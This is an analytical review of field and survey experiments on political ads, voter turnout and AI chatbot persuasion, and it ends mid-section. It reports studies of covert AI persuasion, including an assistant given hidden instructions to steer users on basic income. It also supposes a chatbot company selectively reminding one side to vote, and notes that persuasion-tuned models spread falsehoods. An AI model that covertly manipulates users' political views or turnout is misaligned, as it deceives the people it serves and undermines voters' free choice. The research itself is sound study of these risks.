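Most experiments add a message to everything else that voters see, but Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) removed messages in *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*. This is much closer to the counterfactual that matters for an election result. Working with Meta, which owns both platforms, they studied 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. For the six weeks before the 2020 US election, Meta replaced all political ads with other ads for a random group on each platform. For another group of Facebook users, it removed only ads that advertisers had targeted with their own data, such as lists of supporters.

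Allcott and colleagues removed political ads from some Facebook users' feeds. Users who kept their ads saw an average of 23 political ads a week. After adjusting for the number of outcomes they tested, Allcott and colleagues found that removing the ads had no detectable effect on turnout, vote choice, opinions of Donald Trump or any other main outcome.

Two results would have been statistically significant without that allowance. Facebook users who saw no political ads engaged slightly more with other political content there, such as by liking or commenting on it, though Allcott and colleagues can't rule out chance. Removing only the targeted ads appeared to help Trump, by 0.027 on the study's scale of vote choice. Allcott and colleagues think this was probably chance, since removing all the ads had no such effect. The apparent help for Trump also came mainly from people who would have seen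 relatively few ads.

Allcott and colleagues describe their null findings as precise and say the findings rule out effects above 0.0069 "percentage points" on turnout and 0.027 on the Trump vote. These units are wrong. An effect of 0.027 percentage points would be 27 votes per 100,000 people, which no study of this size could detect. In the supplementary tables, they code turnout as 0 or 1, so 0.0069 means 0.69 percentage points. That figure is only an upper limit, and removing ads from Facebook could have lowered reported turnout by as much as 2.6 points.

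The study codes vote choice as 1 for Trump, −1 for Joe Biden and 0 for anything else. On this scale, 0.027 is a change of 2.7 points in the margin, equivalent to 1.35 percent of people switching sides. In Peru's run-off, an effect of this size on 10 percent of voters would have been just enough to erase the winner's margin. The same effect on half the electorate would shift the overall margin by 1.35 points, so the study rules out large effects but not ones that could decide a close election.

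Removing both parties' ads could also hide their effects if those effects cancel out. Because people mostly saw ads from their own side, Allcott and colleagues could roughly estimate how each party's ads affected its own support. Seeing the ads increased the margin for a user's own party by an estimated 2.0 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 4.2. This estimate is not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the ads had no effect.

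Allcott and colleagues also estimated how many votes campaigns might have gained from their ad spending. If presidential ads include every ad whose text suggests a link to one of the campaigns, $1,000 of spending won at most 30 net votes, which could mean just 15 people changing sides. If they include only ads from groups with financial ties to the campaigns, the limit is 77. For comparison, the paper cites an earlier study of television ads that estimated about six votes per $1,000. The Facebook and Instagram ads might therefore have won no net votes, or several times as many per dollar as television ads.

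The study has other limits. Allcott and colleagues report that only about 75,000 of the 14.6 million Facebook users who saw an invitation completed the first full survey. Among the presidential ads that users saw, 46 percent asked for donations and only 26 percent tried to persuade. Undecided voters also saw fewer political ads than people who had made up their minds. A campaign that aimed persuasive ads at undecided voters might have a larger effect.

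### Why survey experiments find larger effects

Presidential ads in the Swayable tests moved vote choice by an average of 0.8 points, and survey experiments on policy issues often find much larger effects. Field experiments on late contact find an average effect of 0.13 points. People in survey experiments usually see the whole message and answer questions minutes later, before the effect fades. In Florida, only about one in ten brief views became a full view. If an ad affected only people who watched to the end, one that moved vote choice by 0.8 points in a survey would move it by about 0.08 points per brief view, before any fading.

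Kalla and Broockman add that most survey experiments take place outside a campaign or long before election day, when nobody is arguing the other side. Many also ask about policies instead of candidates, and people seem to hold candidate preferences more firmly. Some participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find.

The Swayable tests help separate these explanations. People in these tests saw real ads during real campaigns and answered questions about real candidates, and the effects were still 0.8 to 2.3 points. Full attention and immediate questions therefore probably account for a good part of the gap. This suggests that the survey results correctly measure a message's effect on someone who has just paid attention to it. Predicting votes also requires separate estimates of how many people will pay attention and how much of the effect will last.

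### Do the field experiments understate the effect?

One objection to this evidence is that most field experiments test a single extra contact, while a voter in a competitive race may get dozens. Kalla and Broockman accept that many tiny effects, each too small to detect, could add up. If ten contacts each moved vote choice by 0.13 percentage points and the effects added together, the total would be 1.3 points.

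Allcott and colleagues removed six weeks of advertising, an average of 132 ads per Facebook user, and found at most a few points' change in the margin. In *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) tested a larger dose, eight months of ads, but their evidence concerns turnout, not vote choice. Nobody has randomized everything a campaign does at once. That somewhat weakens the claim that campaigns do nothing, but it isn't evidence of large hidden effects.

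Rival campaigns canceling each other out can't explain Kalla and Broockman's null findings. Their experiments mostly randomized individual voters, and the opposing campaign didn't know who was in which group, so it couldn't direct its reply only at the people who got the message. If the message had worked, those people would have voted differently from the people who didn't get it.

Both parties' ads could change votes yet barely change an election's result, because their effects partly cancel out. Allcott and colleagues estimated that ads moved Democratic users 2.3 points toward Biden and Republican users 1.3 points toward Trump. With 60 percent of these users on the Democratic side, the net shift would be only about 0.9 points toward Biden. The effects of AI-generated ads were less likely to cancel out in the 2026 midterms, because most of those ads came from one side.

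A more serious problem is that nearly all the evidence comes from US general elections, where voters have firm party loyalties and hear a lot about the candidates.

Messages seem to have larger effects where those conditions are weaker. The Swayable averages were larger in lower-level races in 2018 than in the 2020 presidential race. In North Carolina, the leaflets that canvassers left behind appeared to help most in a nonpartisan race for the state's Supreme Court. Evidence from other countries is sparse. Allcott and colleagues calculate that Facebook ads about incumbents' performance in Mexico's 2018 municipal elections produced 23 votes per 1,000 views, compared with less than one for the US ads in their study. The Mexican estimate has a standard error of 14, so it is consistent with both no effect and a very large one. The first round in Peru, with 35 tickets on the ballot, was probably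 more like a US primary than a US presidential election.

### How far the results carry over to AI-generated content

The results apply best to AI-generated ads, letters and scripted calls. These reach voters through the same channels as conventional ones and compete with the same other messages, and a voter may not know or care how a campaign made them. Unless AI makes the message more persuasive, an AI-generated ad in a US general election should have about the same small effect as any other ad.

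Small effects can still add up. At the television rate of six votes per $1,000, the $187 million that campaigns spent promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms would have won about 1.1 million votes across all the races. This estimate is rough because ad prices differ and extra ads probably bring diminishing returns. Human-made ads might have won just as many votes.

AI could make campaign ads more persuasive by giving campaigns more versions to test. Suppose the true effects of presidential ads follow a bell curve with the average and spread found in the Swayable archive, and a campaign can identify its best ad perfectly. In a survey taken immediately after viewing, the best of 10 ads would then have an expected effect of about 1.3 points and the best of 100 about 1.6, so making ten times as many ads would add only 0.3 points. In the 2018 races, where ads' effects varied more, the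 same increase would add about 1.5 points. Real tests contain errors, so actual gains would be smaller.

The older evidence applies less well to deepfakes. Kalla and Broockman expect late messages to fail because voters have already heard the relevant information, but nobody has heard an invented scandal before. A fake that attributes an unpopular position to a candidate might work somewhat like the Oregon letters, which told sympathetic voters something they didn't know. If it matched the letters' 3.9-point effect, it would need to reach about 13 percent of voters to reverse a 1-point margin. However, the Oregon group sent true information to carefully chosen voters, while a fake would also reach hostile voters and might be exposed before people voted.

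Canvassing is the closest comparison for chatbots, since both involve a conversation that responds to the voter's concerns. The canvassing results are a reason not to assume that a good conversation will change a vote late in a general election. But they don't rule out an average effect of up to 1.66 points, which would reverse a 1-point margin if the conversations reached 30 percent of voters. Canvassers would struggle to talk to that many people, though a chatbot might manage it. No canvassing experiment tested how much difference it would make to give voters as many facts as a chatbot can.

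## How much turnout can be raised or lowered

A campaign can also win by changing who votes, and researchers can measure turnout much more precisely than vote choice. US voter files record who voted, so researchers don't have to recruit participants, and an experiment can include millions of people. Coppock, Green and Porter estimated the effect of Facebook videos on vote shares in Florida with a standard error of 0.85 percentage points. Aggarwal and colleagues used voter files to estimate the effect of online ads on turnout, and their standard error was 0.12 percentage points.

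The drawback is that turnout alone doesn't determine who wins. Researchers also have to estimate which side the extra or missing voters were on.

### Letters, calls and visits

The best-known turnout experiment, Gerber, Green and Larimer's *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout* (2008), tested how much a single letter could raise turnout. Before Michigan's August 2006 primary, the researchers sent one of four letters to about 80,000 of the 180,002 households in the study. Turnout was 29.7 percent among registered voters in households that got no letter. A letter that only appealed to civic duty raised turnout by 1.8 percentage points, and one that also said researchers would be studying the recipients' turnout raised it by 2.5. A letter that listed the household's own voting record raised it by 4.9 points, and one that also listed the neighbors' records raised it by 8.1.

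All four effects were significant at the 0.0001 level, which implies standard errors below half a percentage point. The most effective letter cost $1.93 per extra vote, compared with roughly $20 for canvassing. It worked because it used public voting records, which a campaign can print without AI. The setting also helped, because few races in that primary were seriously contested and only 17.7 percent of the state's registered voters voted.

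Ordinary campaign contact raises turnout much less. Green, McGrath and Aronow pooled more than 200 experiments. *Aggregate Effects of Large-Scale Campaigns on Voter Turnout* (Enos and Fowler, 2015) gives their average intention-to-treat effects as 1.0 percentage point for canvassing, 0.7 for mail and 0.4 for phone calls. Among people whom canvassers reached, the average effect was about 2.5 points (95 percent interval 1.8 to 3.3).

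These averages combine low-interest local contests with presidential elections. In *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience*, Mann and Haenschen used 240 US experiments to separate the effects in major elections from those in minor ones. They counted regular congressional and presidential general elections as major and all others, including primaries, as minor. The table gives effects on turnout in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

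| Contact | Effect measured among | Minor elections | Major elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canvassing | People reached | 4.58 (2.97 to 6.18) | 3.05 (1.20 to 4.90) |
| Calls by volunteers | People reached | 3.62 (1.51 to 5.74) | 2.28 (1.12 to 3.43) |
| Calls by paid staff | People reached | 1.66 (0.89 to 2.43) | 0.74 (0.31 to 1.17) |
| Mail with social pressure | Everyone assigned | 2.45 (1.67 to 3.23) | 1.38 (0.31 to 2.45) |
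| Other mail | Everyone assigned | 0.46 (0.26 to 0.66) | 0.28 (0.13 to 0.43) |
| Texts from strangers | Everyone assigned | 0.58 (0.37 to 0.79) | 0.22 (0.05 to 0.39) |

Every type of contact had a smaller average effect in major elections. Mann and Haenschen suggest this is because people who skip those elections are harder to mobilize and other groups are already contacting everyone. The major-election averages may still be too high for presidential races, which account for only 40 of the 240 experiments. Mail in presidential years had an average effect of 0.05 points, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.33.

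Volunteers' calls had larger effects than paid callers' did, possibly because their conversations were less hurried. AI voice systems might hold unhurried conversations on a scale that no campaign could staff, but people would still have to answer the phone, and volunteers now reach about 10 to 12 percent of the people they call. In a major election, an AI system that reached the same share of people as volunteers do, and had the same effect on those it reached, would raise turnout by about 0.25 points among everyone it called, or 250 votes per 100,000 supporters called.

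### Do many contacts add up?

Enos and Fowler estimated the combined effect of calls, letters and visits on turnout in the 2012 presidential election by comparing people who shared a television market but lived on opposite sides of a state line. Viewers in the Denver market saw the same ads and news whether they lived in Colorado, where both campaigns worked hard, or in Wyoming, where the campaigns made almost no effort. Enos and Fowler estimate that the campaigns raised turnout by 7 to 8 points in the most heavily targeted states and brought out 2.6 million extra voters.

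The study wasn't randomized, so the estimate depends on whether voters on both sides of the line would have been equally likely to vote without the campaigns. Enos and Fowler found no differences in 2010 turnout or in political interest before the campaign, which makes this more plausible. Living in a state that might decide the election could still motivate people in ways those checks miss.

The single-contact experiments provide a rough check on the estimate. In Nevada, Mitt Romney's campaign attempted about five phone calls, 0.7 letters and half a door knock per eligible voter. If Barack Obama's campaign did as much, Green, McGrath and Aronow's average effects imply that the two campaigns together raised turnout by about 6 points. With the averages for major elections and realistic contact rates, the total is less than 4 points. If the lower total is right, either the contacts reinforced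 each other or something else raised turnout in those states.

The little direct evidence on repeated contact doesn't suggest that its effect keeps growing with more contacts. Kling and Stratmann (2016), in *The Efficacy of Political Advertising*, placed one, three or six automated calls to the homes of likely Republican voters in 2014. One call raised turnout by an estimated 0.22 points, which was not statistically significant. Three calls raised it by a significant 0.65 points, but the effect of six was small and not significant. Using AI to make ever more calls to the same people therefore seems unlikely to keep raising turnout.

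### A message to 61 million people

Online platforms can reach far more voters than any canvassing operation. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) tested a reminder to vote at the top of Facebook users' feeds on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections. About 60 million users saw a version with pictures of friends who had reported voting, 611,000 saw the reminder without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no reminder.

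Bond and colleagues matched 6.3 million Facebook users to voting records. The reminder to vote that showed friends' faces raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 0.06 to 0.72). The reminder without faces had an estimated effect of 0.00, but its standard error was 0.28 because that group and the control group were small. Even with 61 million participants, the experiment couldn't rule out a half-point effect from the reminder without faces.

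Each close friend who got the message also seemed to make a user more likely to vote, by an estimated 0.22 points. Bond and colleagues calculate that the message produced about 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through friends. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election and found a direct effect of 0.24 points (interval 0.03 to 0.44). Without an adjustment for past voting, the estimate was 0.17 points and no longer significant.

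Facebook showed these reminders to users of all political views, but a platform could remind only one side. If a message had the same effect as in 2010, a platform could add 317 votes, the margin in Minnesota's 1st District, by showing it to about 81,000 of one candidate's supporters and none of the other's. A company whose chatbot answers voters' questions could do the same by reminding only one candidate's supporters to vote. Such a small change in turnout would be hard for outsiders to notice.

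### Eight months of ads against Donald Trump

The ads that Aggarwal and colleagues studied came from Acronym, a left-leaning nonprofit. In the eight months before the 2020 election, it spent $8.9 million on ads against Trump and for Joe Biden in Arizona, Michigan, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. It ran 536 different ads, many of which were news stories it paid to promote, and aimed them mostly at voters with middling support for Trump and little interest in politics. Acronym randomly assigned some voters to a holdout group that was not supposed to see any of its ads.

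Acronym later lost some of its records, so the analysis covers only people aged 18 to 55 whose assignment the researchers could recover. That left 1,711,547 people assigned to the ads and 287,735 in the holdout. Facebook matched about 60 percent of the ad group to accounts, and the matched users received an average of 754 ad impressions each.

The ads changed turnout by an estimated −0.06 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.12 and an interval from −0.30 to 0.17. Aggarwal and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which rejected both an increase and a decrease of a third of a point or more (P = 0.013). These figures cover everyone assigned to the ads. Dividing by the 60 percent match rate gives an interval of about −0.5 to 0.3 points for people the ads could reach.

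An average effect near zero could combine gains on one side with losses on the other. Among people whose modelled Trump support was between 30 and 40 on a scale of 100, the ads raised turnout by 0.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.2. Among those who scored between 60 and 70, the ads lowered it by 0.3 points, with a standard error of 0.3. The difference of 0.7 points was statistically significant (P = 0.036).

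This result is suggestive but fragile. Aggarwal and colleagues also looked for differences by age, race, gender, party and state, and the more comparisons researchers make, the more likely one is to be significant by chance. They had planned to compare registered Democrats with Republicans but lacked party data for 72 percent of the sample, so they switched to the Trump support score after seeing early-voting data but before seeing final turnout.

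*Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* corrects five details without changing any conclusions. For example, Acronym spent the most on persuasion in February, not July.

*A Comment on 'A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment'* (Geissler, Maarouf and colleagues, 2025) reran the original analysis and confirmed its results. Geissler and colleagues then used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that estimates how an effect varies among people. It produced larger and statistically significant estimates for the difference in effect by Trump support and even for the average effect. They attribute the discrepancy to the method and don't think it undermines the original paper.

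That seems right, since a randomized experiment doesn't need a complicated model to estimate an average. The chance of being assigned to the ads also ranged from 63 to 98 percent across demographic groups, and turnout differed widely between those groups. If a method handled the unequal chances badly, differences between the groups could look like effects of the ads.

Even if the difference by Trump support is real, it produced few votes. Suppose a score of 35 means a 35 percent chance of supporting Trump, and the ads affected both candidates' supporters within each group equally. In the two groups of leaners, the ads would then have gained Biden about one net vote per 1,000 people assigned to see them. Acronym spent about $2.70 per person assigned, so each of those votes cost roughly $2,500. The ads may have won other votes by changing people's minds, which the study couldn't measure.

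Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that Russia's $150,000 of Facebook ads could not plausibly have changed turnout enough to decide the 2016 election. At Acronym's cost per vote, that sum would have gained about 60 net votes. Even if the Russian ads were a hundred times as cost-effective, they would have gained only 6,000, and Hillary Clinton lost Wisconsin alone by almost 23,000. This reasoning is convincing for paid ads, but it doesn't cover the unpaid posts of Russia's fake accounts. It also assumes that ads meant to persuade are a good guide to the effects of ads meant to keep people at home.

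### Ads that discourage voting

Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026) studied ads of the second kind in *Targeted Digital Voter Suppression Efforts Likely Decrease Voter Turnout*. According to On Wisconsin, a University of Wisconsin magazine, they recruited more than 10,000 people to install software that recorded every ad they saw in the six weeks before the 2016 election. The most common targeted message promoted an election boycott. The researchers then checked which participants had voted.

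According to a summary, *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* found that the ads were associated with an average drop in turnout of about 1.86 points. This is almost four times the largest drop consistent with the results for Acronym's ads, which averaged 754 impressions per person. An explicit call to stay home might reduce turnout more than an attack on a candidate, but the difference is large enough to make the study's assumptions worth examining.

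The main assumption is that people who saw the ads would otherwise have voted at the same rate as similar people who didn't. The advertisers and Facebook's systems determined who saw the ads, not Kim and colleagues. Kim told WCCN, a Wisconsin radio station, that the advertisers targeted "weaker links" in the Democratic Party, such as people who disliked its candidate or distrusted politics. Such people were probably less likely to vote anyway. If 55 percent of them would have voted without any ads, compared with 57 percent of everyone else, the study would find a 2-point gap even if the ads had no effect.

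Statistical adjustment can remove this bias only if the researchers measured whatever made the targets different. Adjusting for past turnout would help, but it wouldn't account for a regular Democratic voter who had come to dislike Clinton. Errors in measuring exposure could instead hide part of any real effect. The software tracked ads in a web browser, so it probably missed ads that people saw only on their phones. Counting those people as unexposed would make the two groups look more alike.

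The most dramatic figure is harder to defend. WCCN reported that turnout was 14.2 percent lower among nonwhite voters who saw the ads in minority-majority counties of battleground states. But the comparison group was white voters who did not see the ads and lived in other kinds of counties outside the battleground states. Because the groups also differed in race and location, we can't attribute the gap to the ads. A better comparison would be between nonwhite voters in the same counties who did and didn't see them.

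If the effect was 1.86 points, the ads would have had to reach more than 1.2 million Clinton supporters in Wisconsin, close to the number who voted for her there, to reduce her vote in the state by 23,000. If it was 14 points, reaching about 160,000 would have been enough.

According to The Badger Herald, a student newspaper, the researchers calculated that the ads could have kept up to 4.7 million Americans at home. If the ads lowered turnout by an average of 1.86 percentage points, about 253 million people would have had to see them. Bond and colleagues put the US voting-age population at 236 million in 2010, so the 4.7 million figure requires that practically every adult saw the ads.

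The evidence of racial targeting is stronger because it only requires counting who saw which messages. According to The Badger Herald, the targeted nonwhite users were four times as likely as their white neighbors to see the suppressive messages. This shows that someone tried to discourage particular voters, but the number who stayed home is very uncertain.

### The fake Biden call in New Hampshire

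The clearest attempt to suppress votes with AI-generated content came in January 2024. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, a robocall imitating Biden's voice urged Democrats not to vote. *'Not the AI election'* (Tuquero, 2024) reports that a New Orleans magician made the recording for a political consultant in 20 minutes and for $1. New Hampshire's attorney general estimated the number of calls at between 5,000 and 25,000.

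The call did not change who won. Biden, a write-in candidate, won the primary by more than 50,000 votes, so even 25,000 extra votes for his closest rival would not have been enough. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many people, if any, the call kept at home.

Experiments with ordinary robocalls suggest how much the fake call could have changed turnout. Kling and Stratmann cite an average effect of 0.113 percentage points, with an interval from −0.336 to 0.563. For minor elections, which include primaries, Mann and Haenschen found a larger average increase of 0.58 points, with an interval from 0.08 to 1.09, but from only five experiments. If the fake call lowered turnout by the same 0.58 points, it kept between 29 and 145 people from voting.

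The true number could be higher, because none of those experiments used a president's voice to give voters a false reason to stay home. It could also be lower, because journalists exposed the fake before the primary and some recipients may have voted in defiance.

To estimate the effect from turnout records, researchers would need to get the list of numbers called, match it to the voter file, and find a comparable group of people who got no call. The consultant didn't choose the numbers to allow such a comparison, and people on a list of likely Democratic voters would differ from the rest of the electorate in how often they vote. News coverage also reached people who never got the call, so their behavior wouldn't show what would have happened without the call.

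Even with a perfect comparison group, random variation in turnout would probably hide the effect. If about half of the recipients normally voted, the estimate would have a standard error of roughly 0.3 percentage points with 25,000 recipients and 0.7 with 5,000. The 95 percent interval would extend at least 0.6 points on either side of the estimate, so researchers could easily fail to distinguish a 0.58-point drop from no effect.

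## How persuasive AI is in experiments and in ordinary use

A chatbot can hold a different conversation with each voter, whereas the fake Biden call played the same recording to everyone who answered. In experiments, conversations with chatbots change opinions far more than late campaign contact changes votes. But the researchers usually chose the topic, paid people to discuss it and asked for their opinions within minutes. Chatbots have much less influence when people use them for their own purposes.

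### Conversations about candidates

Most of these experiments are about policies, but in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. About 2,300 Americans took part before the 2024 presidential election, and 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles took part before their countries' 2025 elections.

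In the United States, the chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, and the one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward Trump. In Canada and Poland, chatbots produced shifts of about 10 points among people who favored the other side.

Someone whose support for Harris rises from 5 to 9 out of 100 still votes for Trump, so a 3.9-point shift on this scale doesn't mean that 3.9 percent of Trump voters switched. Only people near the middle of the scale are likely to change their vote after such a small shift, and there may be few of them in a US presidential election. Participants only stated their preferences, so the results don't show how anyone voted. To affect votes, the shifts would also have to last until polling day, and shifts in candidate preference may fade faster than shifts in policy opinion because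 both campaigns keep arguing.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, which tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27 percent more persuasive. If a conversation would otherwise move opinion by 10 points, the extra training could raise that to about 15.

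Using a larger model or tailoring the arguments to each person mattered less. A campaign might therefore get most of the benefit by taking a weaker model that is free to download and training it to persuade.

According to The Decoder, a technology news site, filling the conversation with facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies, ahead of storytelling and appeals to moral values. Each additional factual statement was associated with an average gain of 0.3 points. But the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A campaign that tuned its chatbot only for persuasion would probably spread more falsehoods, even if nobody intended that.

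AI-written leaflets and posts can't respond to the reader. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 720 messages from 24 models on ten US issues. Models could already write messages as persuasive as human-written ones, but increasing model size brought diminishing gains in persuasiveness. This is a reason to expect an AI-written leaflet to work about as well as one written by a person.

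### Chatbots against skilled people

Hackenburg and colleagues compared chatbots with human experts. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions from 0 to 100, before and after a typed conversation with a chatbot or a person. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The 56 elite debaters who competed with the chatbots had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the positions they expected to argue best, got about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The table gives effects in points on the 100-point scale, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

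| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for the coaching and spent about eight hours with a tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They used more facts afterwards, but the gain in persuasiveness was not statistically significant.

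The chatbots' lead seems to come from how much they can write. Debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at a human pace, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. A phone call would also limit the AI to the pace of speech, so an AI caller might be no more persuasive than a skilled human one, though running thousands of AI callers would be much cheaper.

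Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person. Some of them would have changed their answers anyway, so the 48 percent doesn't measure the AI's effect alone. But many people did switch sides, at least for a few minutes and on policies they may not have thought much about.

### From opinions to actions

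Elections depend on what people do, and a change of opinion doesn't always lead to action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots could get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, they compared persuasive AI conversations with AI conversations on neutral topics. They counted a signature only if the person entered their name and email address on a separate website and submitted the petition.

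The conversations, which lasted seven minutes on average, raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. In the first experiment, when participants could switch a donation from the group behind the petition to another charity, those who had talked with a persuasive chatbot were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it with the group. In a separate contest, chatbots were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

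The chatbots that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. In the first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.05 between the two effects across 15 versions of the conversation. With so few versions, the 95 percent interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate correlation remains possible. The evidence on strategy is stronger. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but it was the least effective of eight ways to get them to sign, raising signing by 16.2 points. A chatbot that could combine all the strategies raised signing by 23.7 points.

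The effects on opinion came mostly from people who did not already support the petition, while the effects on signing came mostly from people who did. This is a reason to take turnout seriously, since a chatbot that can't win over a candidate's opponents might still get more of the candidate's supporters to vote.

The petition results are a poor guide to how much chatbots would raise turnout, though. Participants could sign a petition within a minute of the conversation, while voters have to remember to vote on the right day and usually have to go somewhere to do it. Hackenburg and colleagues judge their effects comparable to, and in many cases larger than, those in other petition experiments, including ones with canvassers. If chatbots also matched volunteer callers at raising turnout, they would raise it by about 2.28 percentage points among the people they reached in major elections, which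 is the effect of volunteer calls in Mann and Haenschen's review.

### The cost of reaching people

In these experiments, researchers pay people to talk to a chatbot, but a campaign would have to get voters to start the conversation. Chen and colleagues tried to estimate the combined cost of reaching and persuading voters.

A second experiment, with 5,267 people, compared chatbots with real 30- to 60-second campaign ads on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The chatbots were no more persuasive than the ads, which did slightly better, by 0.059 points on a five-point scale.

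Large differences in how the chatbots behaved may explain why this result seems to conflict with their success against debaters. Chen and colleagues' chatbots wrote a median of 281 words in the whole conversation, fewer than the AI in the contest with debaters wrote in an average reply. They relied on listening and building rapport, methods that work for canvassers, and they ran on older models. If chatbots persuade through facts, these ones were not using their main advantage.

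To estimate costs, Chen and colleagues bought ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot, first offering no payment and then $1. They also priced conversations on Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in research. In their May 2025 paper, they compared these costs with those of YouTube ads that viewers can't skip.

| Method | Cost per contact | Assumed effect (points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
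|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid users from Meta ads | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, paid users from Meta ads | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid users from Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The assumed effects matter far more than the prices. In the first experiment, on immigration policy, the chatbot and the human video each still changed support for a policy by about 5 percentage points after a month. Chen and colleagues assumed that in a real campaign a chatbot would keep all of this effect and a video ad would keep 1 percent of it.

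The 1 percent figure comes from a survey of 12 experts and campaign practitioners, where it was the lowest answer and the median was 14 percent. At 14 percent, an ad would have an effect of 0.7 points and cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbots. If ads kept 1 percent of their effect but the chatbots kept only half of theirs, the chatbots would cost roughly $96 to $147 per persuaded voter, and their advantage would mostly disappear.

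The estimate of $48 to $74 doesn't establish that AI persuasion is cheaper than ordinary campaigning. Chen and colleagues reasonably chose a low figure for the effect of ordinary campaigning, since field experiments find very small effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. But the same reasoning should lower the chatbot's figure too. The calculation also counts a change of opinion about college tuition for undocumented immigrants as a vote.

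The findings about scale are more solid. Of 8,253 people who saw the ad offering $1, only 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing such an ad to 130 million Americans would produce about 57,000 votes, or one for every 2,300 people. Prolific's 110,000 US users would provide at most 5,500 votes. Some campaigns reportedly already use AI for two-way text conversations. Campaigns might do better by texting voters directly, but they would still need people to reply.

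Voters may also dislike being contacted by AI. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) described possible campaign contacts to 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom. Some read about a human campaigner and others about a chatbot. In both countries, people who read about the chatbot found the contact less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom to form opinions, and thought worse of the organization behind it. They also wanted more strongly to avoid future campaign contact. But they were not consistently less willing to take part, so the study is better evidence that AI outreach could damage a campaign's reputation than that people would refuse to talk.

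### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

An AI company already has users it could try to influence, so it wouldn't need to recruit anyone. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how far a company could influence its users without their noticing. They built a general-purpose assistant with web search, voice and other common features, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used the assistant for four weeks before the experiment began, so that they would get to know and trust it.

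Velez and colleagues then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

- **Stealth persuasion:** 1,422 people got an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone.
- **Control:** 1,106 people kept the ordinary assistant.
- **Open persuasion:** 632 people kept the ordinary assistant for eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

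The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits naturally into conversations about work and money. In hidden instructions, they told the assistant to raise it only when it fit, at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two. Participants could discuss whatever they liked, but they earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

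After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had been in a conversation that mentioned basic income. Velez and colleagues then gave all three groups an economics news story and suggested topics for conversation, which gave the subject more chances to come up. By the end, 60 percent of the stealth group had been in at least one conversation that mentioned it. The other 40 percent never had, even though the researchers had picked the subject and adjusted the platform to bring it up.

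The next table compares the effects, with 95 percent intervals in brackets. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary. In the last row, support for a payment of $1,500 a month counts as a vote for it, and neutral or opposed answers count as votes against.

| Outcome | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion index, standard deviations | 0.034 (−0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412) |
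| Support for the payment, percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The stealth effect on the opinion index was statistically significant only because Velez and colleagues had planned a one-sided test, which checks for an effect in only one direction. The usual two-sided interval barely includes zero. The 1-point effect on the hypothetical vote was not significant even in a one-sided test.

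#### Why the hidden effect was so small

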